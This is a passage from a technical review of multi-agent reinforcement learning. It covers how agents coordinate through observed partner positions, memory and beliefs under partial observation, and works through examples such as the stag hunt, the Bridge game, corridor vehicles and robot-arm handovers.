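U = 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 100) + 0.5 × (−10 + 0.9U),

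so U = 81.8. The first attempt has an average payoff of 0, which is worse than the safe 5, but a success is useful in every later round. With coin tosses, the risky plan is better whenever the discount factor is above 2/3. The agents must remember whether they have matched, because each new round starts in the same place.

### One step late

An agent can respond to its partner's last move, but not to the move the partner is making now. Simultaneous choices therefore remain uncorrelated given what the agents have observed. For coin-tossing hunters with any discount factor γ, the value when apart is a fraction

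1/(2 − γ)

of the value they would have if they met immediately. This is 67% for γ = 0.5, 91% for γ = 0.9 and 99% for γ = 0.99. If only the next step counts, it is 50%. The delay matters little in a long task where agents can correct their mistakes, but it can be serious if two vehicles collide on the first attempt.

The results of earlier choices must also last long enough for agents to use them. Suppose each hunter starts every step on a new random side. Half the time they start together and can both stay, and half the time they start apart and have to toss coins. They catch a stag in 75% of steps, for a value of 7.5. Success on one step doesn't help them coordinate on the next, because their positions are redrawn. A pair that always goes right would still have a value of 10.

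### Hunters that see their partners

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent Versus Cooperative Agents*, tested whether seeing a partner helps hunters learn a joint task. Two hunters and one or two randomly moving prey shared a grid. A prey counted as caught when each hunter was either on its square or next to it. Both hunters then received a reward, and each paid a small penalty for every move without a catch. The hunters learned by Q-learning, and Tan compared three kinds:

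| Kind of hunter | What it observed |
|---|---|
| Independent | The relative position of the nearest prey in view |
| Passively observing | The same, plus the relative position of its partner if in view |
| Mutual-scouting | Prey and partner, with the hunters also sharing their locations and what they saw |

"Independent" here means that a hunter ignored its partner's position. In all three cases each hunter chose its own moves, so the comparison concerns what the hunters observed.

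With two prey, the independent hunters each learned to go straight for the nearest one. They succeeded when both approached the same prey, but they often chased different ones. An independent hunter could not tell whether its partner was near or far, and the pair's performance kept fluctuating as training continued. Passively observing hunters learned more slowly at first but soon overtook the independent hunters. Mutual-scouting hunters had the slowest start and the best final performance.

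The final ranking was the same with only one prey. The independent pair still did worse than the others, even though the hunters couldn't choose different targets. Tan suggests that hunters who saw their partners learned better ways of closing in on the prey, though the patterns were hard to analyse.

Learning started slowly because there were more situations to learn about. For example, a hunter that sees four squares in every direction can see the prey in 81 relative positions or not at all, which makes 82 observations. If it also observes its partner the same way, there are 82 × 82 = 6,724 combinations. A Q-table needs separate estimates for each combination, so each estimate is based on much less data.

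The difference between independent and passively observing hunters is good evidence that partner positions were useful, because nothing else changed. The further gain from mutual scouting is harder to interpret, because sharing observations also let a hunter find prey outside its own field of view, which can help even if coordination doesn't improve.

In another of Tan's tasks, however, where one hunter could catch the prey alone, sharing observations made training worse for the hunters with the smallest field of view. These hunters tended to lose sight of the prey before their partners could learn to follow their reports.

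*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* found that simulated predators could hunt together using a fairly simple mapping from states to actions, so coordinated hunting doesn't require elaborate reasoning about the partner.

### Crossing a narrow bridge

Fu and colleagues designed the Bridge game as a multi-step version of the XOR game. Two agents start at opposite corners of a grid and must cross a bridge to reach each other's starting point. They can't share a square or swap places in a single step, so one must wait beside the bridge while the other crosses. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal.

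The researchers trained each method with three random seeds. The best possible reward is −0.48.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| Policy gradient, shared policy without labels | −0.64 |
| Policy gradient, shared policy with labels | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate policies | −0.48 |

QPLEX is a value decomposition method like QMIX, but it can represent a wider range of team values. Both methods did badly, and their results varied a lot between seeds. The unlabelled shared policy did better but still fell short of the optimum.

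A shared policy can't specify in advance which agent waits, because the two starting positions are symmetric. But if it selects actions at random, one agent may enter the bridge while the other steps aside. Their positions then differ, so the same policy can have one continue and the other wait. This would explain why the unlabelled policy lost only some of the reward, although Fu and colleagues did not test this.

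In the run that Fu and colleagues illustrate, separate policies learned a convention in which agent 1 always crosses first. When the agents stood at opposite ends of the bridge, the entropy of the joint policy was only 0.01, so they were hardly randomising.

A sequential policy, in which one agent sees the other's action before choosing its own, had an entropy of 0.74 nats in that state, compared with 0.69 for a fair choice between two solutions. The sequential agents could randomise over who crossed first without both entering the bridge. Agents that see only positions could also randomise, but if both tossed coins, they would make incompatible choices half the time and have to try again.

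### Working out a partner's intention

A convention can fail when agents from different teams meet. The table shows the value for hunters who start apart and follow different rules. All the hunters stay put once they are together.

| | Partner always switches | Partner always stays | Partner tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunter always switches** | 0 | 10 | 9.09 |
| **Hunter always stays** | 10 | 0 | 9.09 |
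| **Hunter tosses a coin** | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 |

An agent that tosses a coin loses 0.91 with a well-matched partner, but tossing prevents two hunters from switching sides forever. An agent may do better still if it can tell from its partner's movement what the partner is about to do.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to vehicles that meet in a narrow corridor. Either vehicle can pull into a side space while the other passes, and both solutions are Nash equilibria. The method finds the equilibria in advance by planning rather than reinforcement learning, and lets the vehicles choose between them during the encounter.

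Each vehicle keeps a number, its "opinion", whose sign determines its role. It estimates its partner's opinion by comparing the partner's velocity with the movements that belong to each equilibrium. For example, a partner that has almost stopped is probably waiting. The vehicle then adjusts its own opinion towards the complementary role.

If neither vehicle has a prior preference and both estimates are accurate, the opinions z₁ and z₂ change according to

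dz₁/dt = −cz₁ + ρ tanh[κ(z₁ − z₂)]

and the same equation with 1 and 2 exchanged. The constants c, ρ and κ are positive, and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. For the difference D = z₁ − z₂, subtracting the equations gives

dD/dt = −cD + 2ρ tanh(κD).

When D is small, tanh(κD) is close to κD, so D grows at a rate of 2ρκ − c. If this rate is positive, a small difference between the vehicles grows until they have opposite roles. The sum of their opinions shrinks towards zero, apart from any effect of changing preferences. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, ρ, κ and c all equal 3, so the growth rate is 15. A difference of 0.001 reaches 0.1 in about 0.3 units of time, and the opinions settle near 1 and −1.

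If D is exactly zero, it stays at zero, so identical vehicles still need something to tell them apart, such as sensor noise or a random preference. In the corridor experiment, each vehicle drew its initial preference separately, which did much the same job as the hunters' coin tosses. Qi and colleagues argue that conventional strategies cannot break the symmetry between identical agents, but this applies only to deterministic strategies, since identical hunters can break the symmetry by tossing coins.

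The researchers ran every pairing of four strategies 100 times in simulation. Two strategies always followed one particular equilibrium, A or B. A third gave priority to the vehicle nearer the contested space. These are the success rates (%):

| | Partner follows A | Partner follows B | Partner uses priority rule | Partner reads motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
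| **Follows B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Uses priority rule** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **Reads motion** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even two vehicles with the same priority rule failed in 24% of runs, because noise and delays sometimes gave them conflicting estimates of which was nearer. Reading the partner's motion worked in every run, including those in which the partner ignored the other vehicle.

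In a simulation of two robot arms sorting cubes in a shared workspace, the arms succeeded in all 20 trials with this method, compared with 11 when one arm always had priority and 3 when neither arm's opinion influenced the other's.

These results depend on partners willing to take part in one of the available solutions. The agents must also recognise the same set of solutions and have time to settle their opinions before committing to an action. The theory covers two agents whose choices can be split into independent yes-or-no decisions. The method still relies on delayed information, but this information comes from small movements during an encounter rather than the result of a complete manoeuvre.

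### A partner that pauses

In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether robot arms respond when a partner is late. Their model learns from demonstrations and generates all the arms' actions together, along with predictions of what the arms' cameras will show. They also trained a version in which the parts of the model controlling different arms could not exchange information. In simulation, each arm in this version chose its actions independently given images from its own camera and a shared one.

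In one task, four arms passed a shoe down a line. At the second handover, the researchers held the giving arm still for 16 control steps (0.8 seconds) just after it released the shoe. They compared the receiving arm's movements with its movements in the same episode without the pause.

| | Arms generate actions together | Arms act independently |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay before the receiver started | 12 steps | 6 steps |
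| Median delay before the receiver grasped the shoe | 9 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Success without the pause | 95% | 39% |
| Success with the pause | 99% | 44% |

The independent receiver had no access to the giver's internal state or planned actions, so it must have responded to what its cameras showed. But it responded less than the receiver in the joint model, and the independent team failed most of the time even without the pause.

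The arms did not always need to exchange information. In a task where two arms lifted a barrier, the independent version succeeded 99% of the time and the joint model 100%. In another, where one arm held a lid open while the other placed food inside, the independent version succeeded 54% of the time and the joint model 78%.

Each arm planned 24 control steps at a time, carried out the first eight, and then took a new observation. An independent arm could therefore miss a change in its partner's behaviour for up to 0.4 seconds. The delay in responding to a partner depends on how often the arms replan as well as on their cameras' frame rate.

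### Do agents use what they see?

Open-loop policies did well on several StarCraft maps without reacting to observations. Separate policies could also succeed this way in the Bridge game, where the agents always start in the same corners. Success alone therefore doesn't show that either agent responds to the other's position.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) argues that agents trained together often rely on conventions instead of observations. Its main experiment used a four-agent prediction game. At every step, each agent chose an action and predicted the others' actions, and the team earned more when the predictions were correct. Each agent observed its two neighbours' previous actions. Like observed positions, these give information about what partners have just done.

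The researchers trained the agents with independent PPO and no shared parameters. Some had recurrent networks and others had no memory. They also trained "blind" versions of both, which received no observations, not even of their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed patterns. The table gives average scores over ten seeds:

| Agents | With their training partners | With two partners replaced |
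|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, memoryless | 9.23 | 4.62 |

When paired with their training partners, the blind agents scored almost as well as the others. All the agents could keep to simple, predictable patterns of action, so none needed to observe anything once those patterns were established.

Blind agents show that a task can be solved without observations, but agents that can see might still use them. To check this, Tessera and colleagues estimated the mutual information between observations and actions,

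I(O; A) = Σ p(o, a) log[p(o, a) / (p(o)p(a))],

which is zero if an agent's actions are statistically independent of its observations. They made the same calculation for actions and the recurrent network's memory. Both values were low in the prediction game, compared with a maximum of 8.

The coin-tossing hunters show that observations can be essential even when they have low mutual information with actions. At the first step, each hunter is equally likely to see its partner on the same side or the other side, and the mutual information between what it sees and what it does is 0.31 bits. Over 100 steps, the hunters are apart only 1% of the time on average, and the mutual information falls to 0.035 bits. Yet with random starts, the coin-tossing rule has an average value of 9.55, compared with at most 5 for an open-loop plan, which ignores positions.

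High mutual information can also be misleading. Suppose both hunters always go to the right. At the first step, a hunter switches if it is on the left and stays if it is on the right, so its observation and action have one bit of mutual information. But the hunter ignores its partner's position. A better measure is the mutual information between the hunter's action and its partner's position, given its own position. At the first step, this is zero for these hunters and 0.31 bits for the coin-tossers.

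Replacing partners is a more direct test, because it changes the behaviour that an agent would need to notice. In the prediction game, agents that could see did no better with the new partners than blind agents, which suggests that they had not learned to adapt to what they saw. A fall in performance alone would be weaker evidence, since agents that use observations can also fail in situations they never met in training.

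Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents with two partners that followed fixed cycles of actions. Each partner repeated an action for several steps, then moved to the next, and started every episode at a random point in its cycle. The learning agents could not settle on a convention with these partners, so they had to infer each partner's place in its cycle. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles and predict what came next, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Mutual information was much higher than before. The same kinds of network could therefore learn to use observations when the task required it.

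Results on established benchmarks were mixed. In two-player Hanabi, the mutual information between observations and actions was 69% of its maximum, but memoryless agents did almost as well as recurrent ones. In SMACv2 it was about 22%, but recurrent agents did much better than memoryless ones. Blind agents earned substantial rewards on some tasks in MABrax, where different agents control different parts of one robot's body. In all these tasks the observations contain more than partner positions, so the overall mutual information doesn't measure how much agents' actions depend on those positions.

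Researchers can test whether trained agents coordinate through observed partner positions by changing only the partner's position or movement and seeing whether the agent responds, as Fan and colleagues did by holding an arm still. They can also add the partner's position to the observations and retrain the agents, as Tan did, to see whether the extra information helps them learn a better policy.

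## What the observation space rules out

An agent can respond to its partner only through what it observes. If two situations give the agent the same observation, its policy assigns the same action probabilities in both, even when the best actions differ. Better training can't remove this limit, because it holds for every policy the agent could learn.

### Situations that look the same

Separate agents can carry out a deterministic joint policy only if each agent's action depends on its own observation alone. This is always true when every agent observes the full state, but it can fail under partial observation. For example, if agent 1 has to react to something that only agent 2 sees, separate policies can't carry out the joint policy, even though it is deterministic.

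Noisy observations make states only partly distinguishable. *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic* (Mandersloot, 2020) gives an example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its own observation 80% of the time. If the states are equally likely, a memoryless agent that has to match its action to the state succeeds at most 80% of the time. In general, such an agent's action probabilities in two states can't differ by more than the observation probabilities do, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

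Memory can help. If the state stays the same and the agent follows the majority of three observations, it is right 89.6% of the time. The limit then applies to histories instead of single observations, so the agent must act the same way in any two situations that have given it the same history. If both states always produced the same observation, memory would not help.

### A stag that only one hunter can see

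In a new version of the hunt, a coin toss puts the stag on the left or the right, where it stays. Only the first hunter can see the stag. This hunter starts on a random side and can stay or switch at each step, as before. The second hunter starts at a camp beside the field and at each step either waits or enters one side. Entering the wrong side frightens the stag away, so the second hunter has only one attempt. The hunt ends with a shared reward of 1 once both hunters are on the stag's side.

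The first hunter always goes to the stag. With γ = 0.9, the value depends on what the second hunter sees:

| The second hunter sees | Best plan for the second hunter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The stag | Enter the stag's side at once | 1 |
| Only the first hunter | Wait one step, then join the first hunter | 0.9 |
| Neither | Guess | 0.5 |

A second hunter who sees neither must enter the left with the same probability, λ, wherever the stag is. If the hunter enters at once, the chance of success is at most λ/2 + (1 − λ)/2 = 1/2. Neither randomising nor sharing a random number with the first hunter raises this limit.

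The product form does not cause this loss, because the best joint action is deterministic once we know where the stag is. In Vyaltsev and colleagues' formula for agents that copy an expert, the total correlation here is zero and the missing information is 1 bit.

In the middle row, the first hunter's position supplies that bit. The position is unrelated to the stag's location at the start, but after one move it shows exactly where the stag is, so the second hunter can succeed one step late. A partner's position can therefore carry private information, but only if the partner's policy makes its movement depend on that information. If the first hunter always went right, the second would learn nothing about the stag from the first hunter's position.

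The second hunter also needs to know whether the first has moved yet. A partner standing on the left looks the same before and after the first move, although only the later position is informative. Suppose that the second hunter has no memory or clock, and at every step enters the first hunter's side with probability q. If the first hunter starts on the stag's side, the value is

f = q / (0.1 + 0.9q).

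If the first hunter starts on the other side, the second must happen to wait at the first step, and the value is 0.9(1 − q)f. The average of the two values peaks at about 0.67, when q ≈ 0.39. A second hunter who remembers having already waited once can get 0.9.

### Equilibria depend on the allowed policies

The memoryless pair with q ≈ 0.39 is a Nash equilibrium if the hunters may use only memoryless policies, because the second hunter's q is the best available and the first can't do better than go straight to the stag. If the second hunter may use memory, waiting one step and then following raises the value by 0.23. The pair's Nash gap is therefore 0 among memoryless policies and 0.23 when memory is allowed.

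When agents see the full state, an agent with memoryless partners gains nothing from memory, because it always has a memoryless best response. Under partial observation, memory can help, so an equilibrium claim is incomplete unless it specifies which deviations are allowed. If researchers test memoryless agents only against memoryless alternatives, they may miss an easy improvement that uses memory.

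Jordan and Kamgarpour proved a limit on how much longer memories can help. Suppose each agent uses its last m observations, and the policies are an exact equilibrium of the approximate game in which only those observations matter. Then no agent can gain more than

8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

in the real game by using its whole history. This is twice their bound on the error from forgetting older observations, with H steps and ρ as before. In the earlier example with a window of 17 observations, it comes to about 1.2, out of a possible total reward of 100. Although their learning algorithm needs agents whose movements don't affect one another, this result doesn't.

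For memoryless policies, m = 1 and the bound is 8H², which is larger than any possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. The hunt with a hidden stag also violates the assumption behind the bound, because the stag never moves and old evidence about its position remains useful.

### Soccer with a narrow view

The soccer players that Peshkin and colleagues trained couldn't tell many situations apart. Two learners played against one opponent with a fixed strategy on a six-by-five grid. Each learner observed who had the ball and whether each of the four neighbouring squares was free, occupied or off the field. That makes at most 3 × 3⁴ = 243 observations, while the three players and the ball can be arranged in 73,080 ways. In the middle of the field, a learner couldn't tell which goal was nearer, or whether a neighbour was a teammate or the opponent.

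The players could move, stay or pass the ball. When the researchers removed the pass, the team did significantly worse against an opponent that guarded its goal and against one that chased the ball. Removing it made no difference against an opponent that moved at random, probably because running straight for the goal was enough. Peshkin and colleagues suggest that players who didn't know where they were relative to the goal passed whenever they met the opponent.

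Passing may have partly made up for the narrow view, since it gave the ball to a player with different surroundings. But passing also helps players who can see everything, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A central Q-learner that observed the full state seemed to learn the best joint policy. When it received only the two players' local observations, the policy it learned was sometimes good and sometimes bad.

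The researchers also gave the separate learners a small memory with four internal states, but this did not appreciably help. They expected memory to matter more on a larger field with more players.

### The two highest signals

In the main test by Gupta and colleagues, each of six agents receives a private signal, a random number between 0 and 1. The team scores 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest signals act, and −1 otherwise. An agent's own signal is evidence of whether it is in the top two, but is seldom conclusive. An agent with a signal of 0.8, for example, has a 74% chance.

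A reasonable rule is to act if the signal exceeds 2/3. If exactly two agents do so, they must be the right two. This happens with probability

15 × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ = 0.329.

Gupta and colleagues present 0.329 as the limit for all independent policies, but they derive it by assuming that every agent acts with the same probability. They made the same assumption in their example of choosing exactly two drones out of five, where a fixed choice of two drones solved the task. Here a fixed choice would be right only one time in 15, because the right pair changes with the signals.

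Giving the agents different thresholds may not help either. In a smaller game with two agents, where only the one with the higher signal should act, thresholds t₁ and t₂ succeed with probability s − s²/2, where s = t₁ + t₂. The maximum is 1/2, which equal thresholds can also reach. So 0.329 may be the true limit for six agents, although the paper's argument doesn't prove it.

The proposed method, Action-Graph Policies, succeeded 95.7% of the time. Before acting, each agent received a summary computed from every agent's observation, which gave it information about the others' signals. Cutting the connections between agents reduced performance to about the level of the independent methods. The gain therefore came with shared information at run time.

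One of the competing methods, deep coordination graphs, reached 45.0%, above the supposed limit. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to chance, stochastic policies and centralised training. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that this method also lets agents exchange messages when they act, which is a simpler explanation.

### Why separate observations make planning hard

Peshkin and colleagues couldn't tell how close their soccer players came to the best play possible with such a narrow view, because computing that optimum would have been impractical. Bernstein and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all problems of this kind. Finding the best separate policies is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. The corresponding problem for a single agent with partial observation is PSPACE-complete, which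 is also hard but generally believed to be easier.

A single agent can summarise its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule. Agents that share all their actions and observations can do the same. As Mandersloot explains, they all compute the same joint belief, and a joint policy based on it splits into one policy per agent. Agents with separate observations can't compute this belief. Each must consider what the others may have seen, because that determines what they will do.

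Mandersloot gave independent Q-learners a probability distribution over everything the agents might have observed and done so far. This distribution depends on the task and the agents' policies, but not on what any agent observed in a particular episode, so the agents can calculate it without communicating. Mandersloot tested the learners on a small benchmark in which two agents hear unreliable clues about which of two doors hides a tiger. They consistently found the optimal policy when they also took turns choosing their decision rules, with each knowing the rules already chosen. This let them choose policies that allowed for each other's private clues, although they still couldn't react to those clues directly.

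### How far agents need to see

Planning can be easier if distant agents don't affect one another. DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, study agents that move at most one unit per step and influence each other's rewards only within a distance R. Agents within a larger distance V of each other can see each other and communicate. Agents linked directly or through a chain of such pairs form a group and can choose their actions together. The policies are therefore separate between groups but not within them.

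Two agents that can't see each other are more than V apart. Since each moves at most one unit per step, the distance between them shrinks by at most two. At least

c = (V − R)/2

steps, rounded down, must therefore pass before they can affect each other. If a group ignores everyone out of sight, its mistakes cost nothing until then, and discounting reduces the cost by a factor of about γᶜ. DeWeese and Qu proved that a large class of policies comes within a constant times γᶜ of the best joint policy with full observation. Their earlier work contains a lower bound that matches this up to a constant, so in general no policy with the same visibility can do much better.

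With γ = 0.9, halving the bound requires about 14 more units of visibility. The constant is also large. If rewards total at most 1 per step, the bound falls below the largest possible total reward only when V exceeds R by about 88. For agents that can see just a few squares, the bound is almost uninformative, and performance depends on the details of the task.

A short range of vision also reduces the computation needed for planning, because each group plans only for its own members. In one simulation, 100 agents that could see three squares away moved through a set of connected rooms for 1,000 steps without a collision. DeWeese and Qu computed policies for groups of up to three and used a simple rule for larger groups, which made up 0.9% of all groups.

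### Agents that forget what they saw

Agents that can see only a short distance and have no memory can get stuck. In one of DeWeese and Qu's examples, two agents stand on a line. The leftmost square gives a reward of 200 per step and the rightmost gives 50, but the agents lose 500 if they share a square. One agent already occupies the left end. The second approaches, sees the first and turns back. After one step the first agent is out of sight, so the second forgets it and approaches again, repeating this cycle forever.

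The two agents could earn 2,405 in total, but without memory they earn 2,000, all from the left end. DeWeese and Qu added a memory that keeps estimates of unseen agents' positions, up to a chosen distance. The total was 2,070 with a distance of 3 and 2,328 with a distance of 4. At a distance of 4, the second agent made only one wasted trip before going to the right end for good.

They also show that memory can fully make up for limited visibility if the environment is deterministic and all the agents start within view of one another, because each can then work out where the others will go. As the agents remember partners at greater distances and plan further ahead, their value approaches that of the best joint policy with full observation.

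Memory can also make performance worse. In another example, two agents start within view of each other, separate, and must each choose type 1 or type 2 before meeting again. At the meeting place, two agents of type 1 earn 50 per step, two of type 2 earn 10, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. After they separate, the right-hand agent sees a third agent blocking its path, and passing it as type 1 would incur a penalty of 500. The left-hand agent can't see the third agent.

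| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Best joint policy with full observation | 95.66 |
| Two policies without memory | 2.70 |
| Policy with memory | 0 |

The memoryless agents retained no information about each other and settled for small rewards nearby. The agents with memory went to the meeting place, but the left-hand agent acted as if its partner's path was clear and chose type 1, while the partner chose type 2.

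Separate policies could still have earned 95.66 here if the agents had agreed always to choose type 2, but they would then give up most of the reward whenever the path was clear. If the obstacle is present with probability p and we ignore the small rewards elsewhere, agreeing on type 1 is better when 50(1 − p) > 10, which means p < 0.8. The left-hand agent can't choose the better type each time without seeing the obstacle or hearing about it.

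Another example shows that treating a guess as a fact can reduce reward. While out of sight, the left-hand agent becomes type 2 with probability 51% and type 3 otherwise. Its partner must choose one of the same two types. If the types match, each agent earns 10 per step, and an agent of type 3 earns a further 2 whether or not they match. On average, the pair earns 12.78 per step if the partner chooses type 3 and 11.18 if it chooses type 2. The agents with memory kept only the most likely prediction, so the partner chose type 2 and the pair did worse than a pair without memory.

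### Beliefs about hidden partners

Instead of a single guess, an agent can keep a probability for each place where its partner might be. If a hunter switches sides with probability 0.3 at every step, then n steps after the partner last saw this hunter, the chance that the hunter is on the same side is

(1 + 0.4ⁿ)/2.

This is 70% after one step, 58% after two and 53% after three. The belief adds nothing while the hunter is in view, is most useful just after the hunter disappears, and soon becomes little better than a coin toss.

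*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a cooking game. Each agent saw a seven-by-seven window around itself and had to cooperate with partners it had never met in training. A recurrent network estimated the partner's location and likely actions from the agent's own history. The network learned from the partner's true positions and actions during training but didn't receive them afterwards.

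To see what the beliefs contributed, the researchers set the network's signal to zero and compared the agent's action probabilities with and without it. The difference was small while the partner was visible, grew after the partner left the window, and shrank again when the partner had been hidden for a long time. The network's advantage over simpler methods of estimating location, such as assuming the partner kept moving in the same direction, was also clearest soon after the partner disappeared.

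These results measure actions and accuracy, not reward. To compare reward, the team grouped partners by how often they were out of sight. The agent earned more with the belief signal than without it in every group, and the difference was largest with the partners that were hidden most often. Part of this difference may not reflect the signal's usefulness, because a network trained to use a signal can behave oddly when that signal is removed.

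Separately trained agents provide a fairer comparison. The agents practised with simulated partners, which came from either a standard model or one that had learned from both players' combined views. These are the average rewards in the most open of the four kitchens:

| Model of training partners | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 163.3 | 183.1 |
| Learned from combined views | 181.6 | 249.0 |

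The gain is clear with the better model, but uncertain with the standard one because it is small compared with the variation between partners. The beliefs may be more useful when the training partners behave more realistically, since the beliefs are only as good as the behaviour they were trained to predict.

The advantage over earlier methods also depended on the kitchen. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where a hidden partner had to be somewhere along a narrow loop, the full method scored 125.8, compared with 77.3 for the best alternative. In a kitchen with two separate workspaces, it scored 25.4 against 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

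When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the agent with full observation in the open kitchen, it earned 256.2, hardly more than the 249.0 it earned with the narrow window. Partners were seldom out of sight for long in this kitchen, so we can infer little from this result about tasks where partners are usually out of sight for long.

### Reports from a short-sighted partner

Communication can widen what an agent observes, but the extra information has to be useful for learning. Tan studied this with hunters that could each catch prey alone, unlike those in his joint task. In one experiment, a scout that couldn't catch prey moved at random and reported what it saw. The hunter used these reports only when it couldn't see prey itself. It caught prey in fewer steps with a scout than without one, and the benefit grew with the scout's field of view.

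Tan then let two hunters scout for each other and compared them with two that shared nothing:

| Hunters' field of view | Steps to a catch during training | Steps to a catch in tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Worse with sharing | No significant difference |
| Middle | No significant difference | Better with sharing |
| Largest | Better with sharing | Better with sharing |

Each hunter used a partner's reports whenever it saw no prey itself. Hunters with the smallest field of view lost sight of the prey too quickly for their partners to learn from these reports. Ignoring the reports would have avoided the problem.
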